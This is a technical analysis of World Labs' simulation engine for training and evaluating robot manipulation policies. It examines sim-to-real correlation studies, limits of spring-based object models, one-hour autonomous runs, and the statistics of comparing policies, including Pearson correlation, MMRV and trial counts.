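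The researchers used teleoperation to collect 39 demonstrations of toy packing, 56 of rope routing and 60 of block pushing. They trained four kinds of policy on these demonstrations, with no simulated data. ACT and Diffusion Policy are imitation-learning methods that they trained only on these tasks, while SmolVLA and Pi-0 are vision-language-action models that already had general training. They saved checkpoints of each policy during training.

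They tested every checkpoint from the same starting positions in simulation and on the real robot, using 20 positions for the toy, 27 for the rope and 16 for the block. To match the positions, they overlaid the simulated scene on the live camera image, and an operator moved the real object until the two lined up. The replay experiment described earlier used roughly 900 real runs from 43 checkpoints, which gives some idea of how much hardware time it takes to validate the simulator.

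Scoring differed slightly because people judged the real runs and a program judged the simulated ones. For the toy, the program required more than 3,050 of its 3,095 masses to be inside the box for at least part of the final 3.3 seconds, so a run could pass with about 1.5 percent of the toy sticking out. A strict human judge might call some of those runs failures.

### How well the scores agreed

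The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.944 for toy packing, 0.901 for rope routing and 0.915 for block pushing. The simulator also reproduced some of the changes in success rate during training. With Diffusion Policy on toy packing, success peaked after 5,000 training steps and had fallen sharply by 7,000, both in simulation and on the robot. Testing the checkpoints in simulation would have shown that the last one was worse than an earlier one.

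Even when simulated and real success rates followed the same trend, they sometimes differed noticeably, as they did for SmolVLA on toy packing and ACT on rope routing. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to remaining errors in appearance and physics and to the small number of trials. The second explanation is plausible because if a policy succeeds in 10 of 20 trials, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 27 to 73 percent.

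The team then ran 200 simulated trials of each policy from random starting positions, over a somewhat wider area for the rope and the block. The extra trials make the simulated scores much more precise, but the real scores still rest on 16 to 27 trials each. The lowest correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.897. The study is therefore good evidence that the simulator can separate bad checkpoints from good ones, but it can't show whether the simulator would separate a policy with a 90 percent success rate from one with 92 percent.

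To find out which parts of the simulator mattered, the researchers removed the colour correction in one version and degraded the physics in another. They also compared both with IsaacLab. The correlations were:

| Simulator | Toy packing | Rope routing | Block pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 0.944 | 0.901 | 0.915 |
| No colour correction | 0.805 | 0.714 | 0.529 |
| Degraded physics | 0.694 | 0.832 | 0.905 |
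| IsaacLab | not possible | 0.237 | 0.649 |

Without colour correction, the correlation for block pushing fell by more than 0.38, even though colour has no effect on how anything moves. A slightly bluer table may disrupt a policy trained on a few dozen demonstrations from one camera, though it would hardly confuse a person.

Degrading the physics hurt toy packing the most, with the correlation falling from 0.944 to 0.694. For the toy and the rope, the degraded version kept the best single stiffness from PhysTwin's first search and skipped only the adjustment of individual springs. In PhysTwin's own tests, that adjustment reduced the average prediction error by only 3 millimetres. But when a box is barely big enough for a toy, a slightly stiffer leg can determine whether the toy fits.

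The block does not deform, so the team changed the friction instead, and the correlation hardly moved. On a separate measure of ranking errors, where lower is better, the version with the wrong friction did slightly better than the full one (0.100 against 0.108). Friction could still matter for pushing. Wrong friction may make the task harder for every policy, and a correlation can stay high when all the scores shift together.

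The exact sizes of these drops are uncertain because each correlation comes from a small number of checkpoints. With 16 checkpoints, a correlation of 0.694 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.3 to 0.89. According to *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation* (2026), the study by Zhang and colleagues was the only one to have measured how the accuracy of simulated objects affects agreement with real tests, and it covered only deformable objects. The team released its data, policies and object models, so other laboratories can check the results.

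### Speed

The simulator runs at 5 to 30 frames per second on one graphics processor, depending on how much the robot is touching. A 15-second toy-packing trial at about 30 frames per second therefore takes 15 to 90 seconds to simulate. At that rate, 2,000 trials, the number World Labs ran for each checkpoint in its own evaluation, would take 8 to 50 hours on one processor. Several processors in parallel could finish overnight, and nobody would have to reset the toy between trials.

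Training takes more computation than testing. Reinforcement learning with a million attempts at the same task would take at least 4,000 processor-hours, even at the highest speed. Zhang and colleagues tested policies in their simulator but did not train any there. If World Labs uses a spring model for training, it has probably made the model faster or found a way to learn from fewer attempts. Hong and colleagues cite one such improvement, a 2026 system called Boba, which simplifies the models and simulates many copies at once. PhysTwin's first author also co-authored Boba.

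### Problems with the spring model

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they fit each object to a single type of interaction, and suggest that more varied handling would reveal more about it. This matters because different springs can produce the same motion. For example, two springs joined end to end, each with a stiffness of 70 newtons per metre, act like one spring of 35, and so do springs of 50 and 117. The two pairs would look the same in a video that shows only the free end moving, but they would behave differently if a robot grasped the object in the middle.

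In *EgoPhys*, Kim, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found evidence that this is a practical problem. They fitted one overall stiffness to each new object and used a neural network, trained on other interactions, to predict small local corrections. This gave better predictions than fitting every spring separately, and the local corrections took 10 to 59 times less computing. The method also worked from a single head-worn camera without depth sensing, whereas PhysTwin needs three depth cameras in fixed positions.

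According to *MatPhys* (2026), a related fault is that fitting each scene separately can assign different properties to the same material. *MatPhys* instead predicts the spring values from the material's appearance, which may move too far away from fitting. When Hong and colleagues tested it on 20 of the PhysTwin scenes, its error in predicting later motion was 46 millimetres, twice PhysTwin's 23.

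Even with better fitting, a network of ordinary springs cannot represent every material. A rubber band gets thinner when stretched. Poisson's ratio measures this effect as the percentage by which a material thins divided by the percentage by which it stretches. Hong and colleagues show mathematically that, for small deformations of a material that behaves the same in every direction, a plain 3D spring network always has a ratio of 0.25, however stiff the springs are. In 14 artificial test scenes with true ratios from 0.01 to 0.40, PhysTwin's estimates all fell between 0.237 and 0.252.

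The consequences are small but could matter in a tight space. If a gripper squeezes a block with a Poisson's ratio of 0.4 by 10 percent, the block should bulge sideways by about 4 percent, but the spring model would bulge by only 2.5 percent. On a block 100 millimetres wide, the difference is 1.5 millimetres. *MorphTwin* corrects most of this error by adding masses inside the network that can move independently. But its prediction error on the real recordings was 22.1 millimetres, compared with 23.0 for PhysTwin, so most of the error on those recordings probably has other causes.

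Thin objects such as cardboard flaps are even harder. Suppose three masses lie in a row, 10 millimetres apart, with a spring between each pair of neighbours. The row can fold at the middle like a hinge without changing the length of either spring, so nothing resists the bend. PhysTwin can add a longer spring between the two outer masses, but if the middle mass rises 1 millimetre out of line, that spring shortens only from 20 millimetres to 19.9, so the network needs a great many springs to resist bending properly. *BendTwin* (2026) gives each group of three neighbouring masses its own bending stiffness, which allows a sparser network.

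*HermiteTwin* (2026) replaces the springs with a continuous curved sheet. In recordings of real robots handling thin objects, it predicted later frames more accurately than spring models did, so a sheet is a more natural choice than springs for the flaps in World Labs' box-packing task. But *HermiteTwin* has so far predicted only the later parts of interactions after being fitted to the earlier parts. The paper lists prediction under unseen actions as future work, and a policy learning in simulation constantly produces such actions.

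## Five one-hour runs by policies trained only in simulation

The five one-hour runs that World Labs reported covered these tasks:

| Task | Robot | What the robot had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Power cord | RB-Y1 | Route a flexible cord around a refrigerator with two arms |
| Cables | YAM | Slide and route cables, plug them in and unplug them |
| Test tubes | Flexiv arm | Grasp tubes and place them with little room for error |
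| Markers | xArm | Pick thin, similar markers out of clutter one at a time |
| Pencils | xArm | Pull single pencils out of a dense pile |

The five runs used four kinds of robot, since both picking tasks used an xArm. Renascence's *World Labs turns one real-world robot task into thousands of simulated variations* (2026) instead reports five platforms. A fifth kind of robot, the ALOHA, packed boxes with a policy trained entirely in simulation, but World Labs gives no duration for that task. Huxiu's *李飞飞的World Labs新发布的世界模型，是真的世界模型吗？* (2026) nevertheless lists box packing among the hour-long runs.

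World Labs ran the box-packing policy again under changed lighting. This was a sensible check, because Zhang and colleagues had found that even a small colour error could disrupt a policy. But World Labs shows only a recording and gives no success rate. The test also didn't vary the physics, which is harder to simulate correctly, as it would have with a stiffer box or one with a worn crease.

An hour without help is more impressive for the cables and test tubes than for the pencils, because mistakes with them are harder to recover from. If a robot misses a pencil, the pencil is usually still in the pile and the robot can try again. If it picks up two at once, it can drop them and start over. A test tube 16 millimetres wide in a 17-millimetre hole has half a millimetre to spare on each side, and a tube that falls may break or roll out of reach. A badly handled cable can end up somewhere the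 policy has never practised retrieving it from.

### What an hour can show

If a robot fails at random, λ times an hour on average, the probability that it runs for t hours without a failure is e^(−λt). A robot that averages three failures an hour therefore has about a 5 percent chance of a perfect hour. So one perfect hour gives a 95 percent upper bound of about three failures an hour, or an average of at least 20 minutes between failures. At that rate, someone would have to rescue the robot about 24 times in an eight-hour shift.

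The real failure rates may be far lower, but an hour is too short to tell. World Labs writes in its introduction that the robots operate reliably "for hours", but each run it documents lasts one hour. World Labs would need about 24 hours without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that a robot averages at least eight hours between failures.

Together, the five perfect hours give a somewhat better result: an average failure rate of less than about 0.6 an hour across the tasks, or one failure every 100 minutes. But a single difficult task could account for most of the failures.

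These calculations also hold only if World Labs reported every run it attempted. A robot that fails once an hour on average has a 37 percent chance of completing an hour without a failure, so a team that kept trying would need fewer than three attempts, on average, to record one such hour. World Labs may well have succeeded on the first attempt at every task, but it has not published the number of attempts.

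The number of completed cycles is also missing. A robot that moves a test tube every 20 seconds makes 180 transfers in an hour, and 180 successes in a row would imply, with 95 percent confidence, a failure rate below about 1.7 percent per transfer. At two minutes per transfer, the robot makes only 30, and the failure rate could be as high as 9.5 percent.

It's also unclear what World Labs counts as a failure. It says that the policies worked for extended periods "without failure or human intervention", but its descriptions of the individual runs mention only intervention. An xArm that tried to grasp a pencil every ten seconds and succeeded 70 percent of the time could run for an hour without intervention and still miss 108 times in 360 attempts, which would matter to a factory manager.

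World Labs doesn't explain how the objects got back to their starting positions, either. The cable task may reset itself, since unplugging a cable prepares it for plugging in again, but the pencils have to be put back in the pile. If they always go back in much the same arrangement, an hour-long run tests endurance more than the ability to handle new situations.

An hour is fairly short compared with other recent demonstrations. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, said in Automated's *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI* (2026) that one of the company's robots spends all day assembling boxes at a chocolate factory. Levine calls this an experiment and gives no failure rate, so his account doesn't show that the robot is more reliable. The factory is also across the street from the company's offices, which presumably makes problems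 easier to fix.

### Training with information a real robot lacks

World Labs has not disclosed which learning algorithm it used. It says that simulation lets policies learn from both successes and failures, which sounds more like reinforcement learning than just copying demonstrations. But a policy could copy simulated demonstrations first and then improve by trial and error, which would save a lot of time. Levine told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that robots take far too long to learn from their own experience unless they already know something about the task.

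With any of these methods, a simulator can supply information that is difficult to obtain on hardware. World Labs mentions exact object positions, contacts, forces and the results of alternative actions. Suppose a robot is learning to plug in a cable. If the plug is d millimetres from its final position and presses against the socket with a force of F newtons, the reward could be

r = −d − 2·max(0, F − 10).

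A plug 6 millimetres away that touches nothing scores −6, but a plug 3 millimetres away that is jammed against the rim with 14 newtons scores −3 − 8 = −11. The policy therefore learns to back off when the plug jams instead of pushing harder. On a real robot, the gripper may block the cameras' view of the plug, and measuring the force takes another sensor. The simulator provides both the distance and the force during training, and the finished policy can work without them.

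Another common method trains two policies, a teacher and a student. The teacher receives the exact state s from the simulator, which makes the task much easier to learn. The student receives only the observation o, as it would on a real robot, and is trained to match its action, π_S(o), to the teacher's, π_T(s), just as ordinary imitation matches an operator's. The student can control the simulated robot during this training, while the teacher supplies a better action in each state the student reaches. This helps with the accumulating errors of ordinary imitation, because the student gets examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. World Labs may use something like this, but it hasn't said so.

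A simulator can also return to an earlier moment. If a plug is 2 millimetres off centre and catches on the rim of a socket, the program can save the state, try a push to the left, restore the state and try a push to the right. On hardware, the first push moves the cable, and nobody can put it back in exactly the same shape. After a failure, the program can restore the starting state in a fraction of a second, without anyone having to untangle a power cord.

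World Labs also varies speed in simulation. When a robot makes the same movement twice as fast, its accelerations are four times as large. A cable hanging from a gripper that accelerates steadily at 2 metres per second squared leans back about 12 degrees. At double speed, the acceleration is 8 metres per second squared and the cable leans back about 39 degrees, so the policy has to learn to bring the gripper to the socket with the cable in a quite different position. World Labs hasn't published the robots' speeds in the five runs or compared them with teleoperation.

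### Practising the hard cases

World Labs describes training and testing as a loop. The team tests a policy in simulation, finds conditions where it fails, generates more practice in those conditions and retrains it before returning to hardware.

For example, suppose a cable-plugging policy fails 2 percent of the time when the socket is tilted by less than 10 degrees, 5 percent between 10 and 20 degrees, and 40 percent between 20 and 30. If the team divides the next round of practice in proportion to these failure rates, about 85 percent of it goes to the most tilted sockets and 4 percent to the least tilted. The team should keep some of the easy cases, because a neural network can get worse at things it no longer practises.

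This rule fails when a task is impossible. If the simulator produces a box that is too heavy for the arms, the policy fails every time and the rule keeps adding more heavy boxes. Levine described a better target to Automated, borrowing the "zone of proximal development" from child psychology. The most useful tasks are those that the robot can already attempt sensibly but can't yet do reliably. A simple way to favour them is to weight each condition by s(1 − s), where s is the success rate. The weight is highest when the policy succeeds half the time and falls to zero when it always fails or always succeeds.

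A policy trained by trial and error can also learn to rely on mistakes in the simulator. In the earlier friction example, a finger could push a simulated cardboard flap at 24 degrees without slipping, but it would slip on the real one. If that push closes the box slightly faster, reinforcement learning will favour it. Varying the friction helps because the push then fails in some simulated attempts.

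A weakness that the simulation doesn't reproduce is harder to deal with. If cardboard softens in a damp warehouse but stays stiff in every simulation, the loop will never expose the problem, and someone has to notice it on a real robot. World Labs says real-world outcomes will improve both the simulations and the policies, which is a reasonable solution but requires real data.

### What "zero real-world training data" means

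World Labs says it trained the policies it shows with "zero real-world training data". Near the end of the same announcement, it says the engine trains policies with "minimal real-world training data". World Labs doesn't explain the difference, but both could be accurate if these policies used none and some customers' policies use a little.

"Trained only in simulation" most plainly means that the policies were not trained on any images or actions recorded on a real robot. That would still be a substantial achievement, because the standard recipe begins with hundreds of expert demonstrations on a real robot, according to Robohub's *Interactive world simulator for robot policy training and evaluation* (2026).

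The phrase "trained only in simulation" can't describe the whole process, because the reconstruction uses recorded demonstrations. Those demonstrations might serve only to check the physics, or they might also provide the movements that the policies learn.

Other research shows how much a few demonstrations can contribute. *Real2Render2Real* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) used a phone scan of the objects and a single video of a person doing the task. The system tracked how the objects moved in the video and rendered thousands of robot demonstrations from it, without teleoperation or a simulation of the objects' physics. The resulting training data contains no real robot recordings, but a person still supplied the basic movement.

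PhysicsGen, a system from MIT, expanded 24 human demonstrations into thousands of simulated ones. In a virtual test, a floating robotic hand trained on the larger set turned a block to a target position with 81 percent accuracy. MIT's *Simulation-based pipeline tailors training data for dexterous robots* describes this as a 60 percent improvement over training on the human demonstrations alone. If World Labs expands its recordings in a similar way, "zero real-world training data" would be true only of the expanded set. Renascence writes that the engine starts from one physical demonstration, but World Labs refers to one *task* and doesn't say how many demonstrations it records.

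Yunzhu Li says in StationLM's transcript that simulated data can train a policy from scratch or post-train an existing model, such as a VLA. World Labs hasn't named the models behind the five runs. If it started with a VLA, some of its policies' ability would come from the robot recordings used to train the VLA, and only the final stage of training would have taken place entirely in simulation.

The commercial value of going from a little real data to none is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues used 60 demonstrations for block pushing, which would take two hours to collect at two minutes each, including the reset. Eric Jang, a roboticist, writes that strong open-source VLAs are making it easier to get robust abilities with "a bit of post-training data". A customer who can get a good policy that way might not want to pay for a detailed reconstruction to save a few hours of teleoperation.

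Simulation is probably more useful after those first two hours, when the policy works most of the time and needs practice with thousands of unusual cases. World Labs could test this by training the same network on 60 real demonstrations, on simulated data and on both, then running all three versions on the same robot. It has not published such a comparison, so its results show that simulated training can work for these tasks, but not how much better or cheaper it is than training on real demonstrations.

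### Levine's objection

Levine's objection has more to do with where a robot's knowledge comes from than with the problem Casado attributes to it, that simulations eventually depart from reality.

Levine told Patel that experience a system creates for itself lets it rehearse skills and consider alternatives but can't teach it anything new about the world. For example, a robot can practise a million simulated pushes with friction coefficients between 0.3 and 0.6 and become good at all of them, but it can't learn from them that the real coefficient is 0.7. In a traditional simulator, Levine said, the knowledge comes from a person who writes down the equations. He expects the best synthetic experience to come from learned models that capture finer details than a person could write down, and those models have to learn from the real world.

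This is a good argument against expecting a simulator to yield knowledge of physics by itself. It is less of a problem for World Labs, because reconstruction puts real information into the simulator. But the policies still can't contain more information about the real task than the reconstruction, the engineers and any pretraining have supplied.

Levine's essay *Sporks of AGI* is about substitutes for real robot data, such as simulation and videos of people. Commenters add that as a model becomes more capable, it gets better at distinguishing the substitute from real data, and may then learn one behaviour for simulation and another for reality. Engineers can try to hide the differences, but this may also hide information the model needs. According to one commenter, Levine concludes that such data should supplement real data, not replace it.

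Some readers disagree. One suggests that domain randomization could reduce the problem and that simulations might improve faster than the models' ability to recognise them. Another points out that tennis players can develop most of their skill in drills before they face strong opponents, so the useful question is how much real-world experience a robot needs.

A policy trained only in simulation avoids part of this problem, because it has never received a real image and so can't have learned to treat real images differently. But every real image is slightly unfamiliar to it. Separate behaviours are more likely when a policy trains on a mixture of simulated and real data, which is roughly what Yunzhu Li wants.

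Li told Casado that simulation and real data "don't contradict with each other". In his plan, much of the real data would improve the simulator, so a policy could still practice mostly on simulated images. Levine, by contrast, told Automated that simulation and video will be most useful when added to models that have already learned from a lot of real data.

Fei-Fei Li compared practising unrecorded events in simulation to the way people imagine possible outcomes and football teams plan for a match. Levine mostly agrees about the need for this. He told Patel that making the best decision always requires asking whether a different action would have been better. But he thinks a *value function* could answer that question instead of a simulator. This is a network that estimates how well things are likely to turn out without predicting each step. A value function trained on real attempts could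 learn that tugging on a tangled cord usually ends badly, without modelling the cord.

Fei-Fei Li gave Waymo as a self-driving example, saying it uses billions of hours of simulation and relies on simulation more than on real driving. But World Labs itself says that some of the most successful self-driving cars run on models trained with both. This example supports a large role for simulation, but it's a weak argument for leaving out real data, and it fits Levine's position about as well as World Labs'.

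Levine also disputes the premise that real data is too expensive to collect. He told Automated that the work is no harder than building a house or a bridge, and that a million deployed robots would produce more experience than anyone could use. He has a commercial interest in this view, as World Labs has in the opposite one. His argument also depends on getting robots good enough to deploy, which he plans to do in stages, collecting more data as the models improve. Simulation could shorten the early stages, at least for a narrow task such as moving test tubes.

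It would help less with some of the problems Levine now considers hardest. In one of his company's tests, a robot washed a plate, dropped it on the floor, picked it up and put it away with the clean dishes. A simulator could reproduce the fall perfectly and still reward the robot for putting the plate away, unless someone had thought to add a rule that dropped plates must be washed again.

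## The cube-handover test of simulated evaluation

World Labs' evidence that a simulation can predict which policies will do better on hardware comes from a single task, the ALOHA cube handover. World Labs ran a series of checkpoints through this task in closed loop, both in simulation and on the real robot, and compared the scores.

Each checkpoint was tested in 2,000 simulated trials and 100 real ones. Half the starting positions were in distribution (ID) and half were out of distribution (OOD), so the comparison for each condition uses 1,000 simulated trials and 50 real ones.

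World Labs reports that policies that did better in simulation also did better on hardware. This held across different network architectures and training configurations, and for both groups of starting positions. Simulated scores tracked the real ones as they improved during training and as they levelled off. The policies also succeeded and failed at similar cube positions in simulation and on hardware. World Labs plots these results in charts but does not state the success rates, correlation or number of checkpoints in its text.

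World Labs doesn't name the architectures either. *Evaluating Real-World Trained Policies in Simulation*, a similar study that Yunzhu Li co-wrote with Xu, Patel and colleagues, tested ACT, Diffusion Policy and π0.5, a successor to Pi-0. The handover test may therefore have used some of the same architectures.

It's also unclear whether the post-training data were real or simulated. Simulated scores will tend to be too low for policies trained on real images, because the simulator's images differ slightly from their training data, and too high for policies trained in the simulator. If the charts include both kinds of policy, a correct ranking is more impressive because the two biases shift scores in opposite directions.

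### Near-failures

World Labs also shows two pairs of matched runs, each with one run in simulation and one on the robot. In one pair, the cube starts near the edge of the area the policy can handle. In both runs, the policy grasps the cube close to its edge rather than near its centre as usual, and almost drops it, but still completes the handover. In the other pair, the policy fails in the same way in both runs.

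A match between simulation and reality on a near-failure is better evidence that the simulation is accurate than a match on an easy success. An error of a few millimetres in the simulation makes no difference if the gripper closes on the middle of a cube, but it could decide whether the cube falls if the gripper closes on only the last few millimetres. World Labs argues that a simulation has to reproduce behaviour near the boundary between success and failure to be useful for improving a policy. This makes sense, since those are the starting positions where more practice can change the outcome.

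But two pairs can't show how often the outcomes match. World Labs could have reported the percentage of starting positions that had the same outcome in simulation and on hardware, along with the percentage expected by chance. If a policy succeeds 90 percent of the time in each, and the outcomes are independent, they match in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent of trials. Near the boundary, where the policy succeeds about half the time, chance agreement is only 50 percent, so a high match rate would be much stronger evidence that the simulation predicts real outcomes. Even a perfect simulator might not reach 100 percent, because two runs on the same real robot from the same position can end differently.

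The similar regions of failure are stronger evidence than the two pairs, because they draw on all the trials. The map from real trials is coarse, though. If World Labs divided the OOD area into 25 squares, each would have 40 simulated trials and only two real ones. Fifty real trials are enough to show that a policy does much worse on the left side of the table than on the right, but not to locate the boundary of the failure region precisely.

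### The same decisions as reality

According to World Labs, a simulation can be useful without matching real-world success rates exactly, as long as it supports the same decisions. It has to show where policies fail, which policies are better, and whether an improvement during training will carry over to hardware. Suppose three checkpoints succeed 60, 75 and 90 percent of the time on the robot but 40, 55 and 70 percent in simulation. Every simulated score is 20 points too low, but a team would keep the third checkpoint either way.

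Huxiu compares this to the Wright brothers' wind tunnel. The air in the wooden box was nothing like the sea wind in North Carolina, but the brothers could still use it to find out which of two wings was better, and they tested more than a hundred wings in one winter.

Simulated scores can be wrong for mundane reasons that affect every policy. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), a team at the Toyota Research Institute found that all its policies did better at turning a mug upright on real robots than in simulation. The simulator stopped each trial at a fixed time, while human operators let the robot finish. When the team applied the same time limit to the real trials, success rates fell to levels similar to those in simulation. An error like this makes the simulated success rate misleading but may have little effect on the policies'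 ranking.

Ranking checkpoints in simulation is enough to screen them for hardware tests. For example, testing 20 checkpoints 100 times each on hardware takes about 67 hours at two minutes per trial. If simulation narrows them to four, the hardware tests take about 13 hours. The simulator doesn't have to put those four in the right order, as long as they include the best checkpoint.

Some decisions depend on the actual success rate. In the talk with Casado, according to StationLM, Yunzhu Li described evaluation as finding out whether a checkpoint works 95 percent of the time or 99.9 percent. The first fails once in 20 attempts and the second once in 1,000, so a factory might accept only the second. A simulator that only ranks policies correctly isn't enough for that decision, because even the best of 20 checkpoints may be too unreliable to use. World Labs' standard therefore suits developing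 a policy better than deciding whether to deploy it, and the company recommends hardware tests for the most promising policies.

### SIMPLER

The idea is at least two years older than the World Labs engine. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* that policies' relative performance in a test simulator should correlate strongly with their relative performance in the real world, but that the simulator doesn't have to copy the real scene exactly. Their system is called SIMPLER. Sergey Levine is a co-author, which is consistent with his objection to simulation because that objection is mainly about training data.

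SIMPLER tests policies trained on real data. Its simulated scenes copy two common laboratory setups, one with a Google robot and one with a small WidowX arm. The team pasted a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects, coloured the objects and the arm to match real images, and adjusted the simulated motors until recorded actions moved the simulated arm along the same path as the real one.

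They were much less careful about the physics of the objects. They looked up the typical density of each material by asking GPT-4 or searching Google, and set friction by material too. To test whether this mattered, they varied the weight of a Coke can, the friction of the gripper and the friction in a drawer's joints. Success rates changed by up to 15 percent, but the simulator still ranked the policies well.

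SIMPLER also passed a test that World Labs doesn't report attempting. In simulation, the success rate of a policy called Octo-Base ranged from 0 to 29.3 percent depending on the colouring of the robot's arm, while another policy, RT-1-X, was less sensitive to the arm's appearance. SIMPLER's team then wrapped the real arm in gift paper and found the same difference between the two policies. This is stronger evidence than agreement between two finished sets of scores, because the simulated result came before the real experiment. World Labs says its simulations predict real performance, but doesn't say whether it recorded the simulated rankings before running the hardware trials.

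### Measuring agreement

The most common measure is the Pearson correlation, r. If policy i succeeds at a rate Rᵢ on the robot and Sᵢ in simulation, and R̄ and S̄ are the averages over all the policies, then

r = Σᵢ(Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) / √[Σᵢ(Rᵢ − R̄)² · Σᵢ(Sᵢ − S̄)²].

The correlation coefficient r is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if they lie exactly on a falling one. Subtracting 20 points from every simulated score or halving them all leaves r unchanged.

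Li and colleagues pointed out two problems with relying on r alone. It penalises a simulator whose scores follow a curve, even if the ranking is perfect. It also becomes unreliable when all the policies are about equally good, because then the small differences between them are mostly noise. They therefore introduced the mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV. For each pair of policies, define

Vᵢⱼ = |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if simulation and reality put i and j in a different order, and 0 otherwise.

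For N policies,

MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ Vᵢⱼ.

The score averages each policy's worst ranking mistake, where the size of a mistake is the difference between the two policies' performance on the real robot. A score of zero means there are no ranking mistakes. Swapping two policies adds very little to the score if they differ by 1 percentage point on the robot, but a lot if they differ by 50.

Here is an example with three policies:

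| Policy | Real success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The averages are 0.733 and 0.583, and the correlation is 0.0967 / √(0.0867 × 0.1217), or about 0.94. The only ranking mistake is between A and B, which differ by 0.1 on the robot. The worst mistake is therefore 0.1 for A, 0.1 for B and 0 for C, and the MMRV is 0.2/3, or about 0.067.

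Both numbers look good, but a team that trusted the simulator would wrongly choose B. On a robot that makes 1,000 handovers a day, that would mean 200 failures instead of 100. Adding seven much worse policies that the simulator ranks correctly would reduce the MMRV to 0.02, but the team would still choose B. A team that needs only one policy should also calculate how much real-world success it loses by choosing the policy that scores highest in simulation. Here the loss is 10 percentage points.

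The correlation can also be lower when the ranking is better. Suppose three policies succeed 30, 60 and 90 percent of the time on the robot and 2, 5 and 90 percent of the time in simulation. The order in simulation is correct, so the MMRV is 0, but r is only 0.88.

Combining ID and OOD trials can inflate the correlation between simulated and real success rates. Suppose policy A succeeds in 90 percent of real ID trials and 40 percent of real OOD trials, and policy B in 85 and 35 percent. In simulation, A scores 80 and 30 percent, and B scores 85 and 35. The simulation ranks the two policies in the wrong order under both conditions, but the correlation across all four points is 0.98, because both policies do worse, in simulation and in reality, when the cube starts in an unfamiliar place. A published correlation for the handover test would therefore be more informative if World Labs calculated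 it separately for ID and OOD trials.

Both measures are still in use. *H2RBench* (2026), a benchmark for robots that learn from human demonstrations, reports them along with Spearman's correlation, which compares only the rankings.

SIMPLER's average results for six checkpoints on three Google robot tasks were:

| Way of predicting real performance | Pearson r | MMRV |
|---|---|---|
| Error in copying held-out demonstrations | 0.308 | 0.375 |
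| SIMPLER with randomly varied visuals | 0.778 | 0.143 |
| SIMPLER with matched visuals | 0.924 | 0.056 |

The first row shows that, in these tests, how closely a policy's actions matched recordings it hadn't trained on was a weak predictor of whether the policy would work. Teams may be tempted to rely on this measure because it is easy to compute.

SIMPLER's good results may not carry over to newer policies. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested five recent VLAs on a different real robot and found that SIMPLER's average correlation with real results was only 0.402, with an MMRV of 0.128. This wasn't a direct repeat of the original study, and five policies are too few for a precise estimate, since a single correlation of 0.4 among five policies has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.74 to 0.95. Still, the result suggests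 that a simulator needs to be checked again when the policies change.

In the same study, unfamiliar objects hurt the policies' performance on the real robot most, followed by changes in layout. Of the three simulators in the study, only the one that ranked the policies most accurately got this order right. This supports World Labs' decision to compare where policies fail as well as how often. But World Labs has reported that comparison only for different cube positions, so it isn't known whether its simulator would correctly predict that a new object is harder than a new position.

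### What 50 real trials can confirm

If a policy's true success rate is p, the usual 95 percent margin of error after n independent trials is about 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n). In percentage points, this gives:

| Trials | Margin at 90% success | Margin at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±19 | ±31 |
| 50 | ±8 | ±14 |
| 100 | ±6 | ±10 |
| 1,000 | ±2 | ±3 |

*RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, gives almost the same margins for 10 and 100 trials. In the handover test, nearly all the statistical uncertainty comes from the real robot's trials, so running more simulated trials would hardly reduce it.

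Comparing two policies takes more trials than measuring one, because both scores are uncertain. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference at the 5 percent significance level, each policy needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

trials. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of success. For Yunzhu Li's example of 90 against 92 percent, this is 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.0736)/0.0004, or about 3,200. For 60 against 70 percent, it is about 353, and *Physical AI* gives 356 from a slightly different formula.

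By this calculation, even World Labs' simulated trials are too few for Li's example. With 1,000 independent trials of each checkpoint, the chance of detecting the difference is about 35 percent. Using all 2,000 raises it to about 60 percent, if the difference is the same in and out of distribution.

Comparing two policies in simulation takes fewer trials if both start from exactly the same positions. Suppose only the better policy succeeds from 3 percent of the positions, only the worse one succeeds from 1 percent, and both succeed or both fail from the rest. About 780 shared positions are then enough to detect the 2-point difference. World Labs doesn't say whether its checkpoints shared starting positions. If they did, 1,000 trials might be enough to tell similar policies apart in simulation.

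Fifty real trials can't confirm such a small difference. If two policies' true success rates are 92 and 90 percent, the worse one will score higher in about 30 percent of such tests and tie in another 13 percent. If the true rates are 90 and 80 percent, the worse one will score higher only about 6 percent of the time. A test this size has an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result only if the gap is at least about 22 points, for example 90 against 68 percent.

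Matched positions help less on the robot. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, detecting a 20-point difference takes 57 matched pairs of trials if the two policies' outcomes differ in 30 percent of the pairs. With 50 pairs, the smallest detectable difference would therefore be about 21 points.

World Labs' claim that simulation preserves the ranking of policies can therefore be checked for policies that differ by 20 points or more, but not for close ones. If several checkpoints were within two or three points of each other, even a perfect simulator would probably rank some of them differently from the real scores.

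The whole set of checkpoints can show more than any single pair. If ten checkpoints range from 10 to 90 percent and their simulated and real scores rise together, that is convincing evidence that the two are related, even if no two neighbouring checkpoints differ significantly. But much of that evidence would come from checkpoints too weak to consider deploying.

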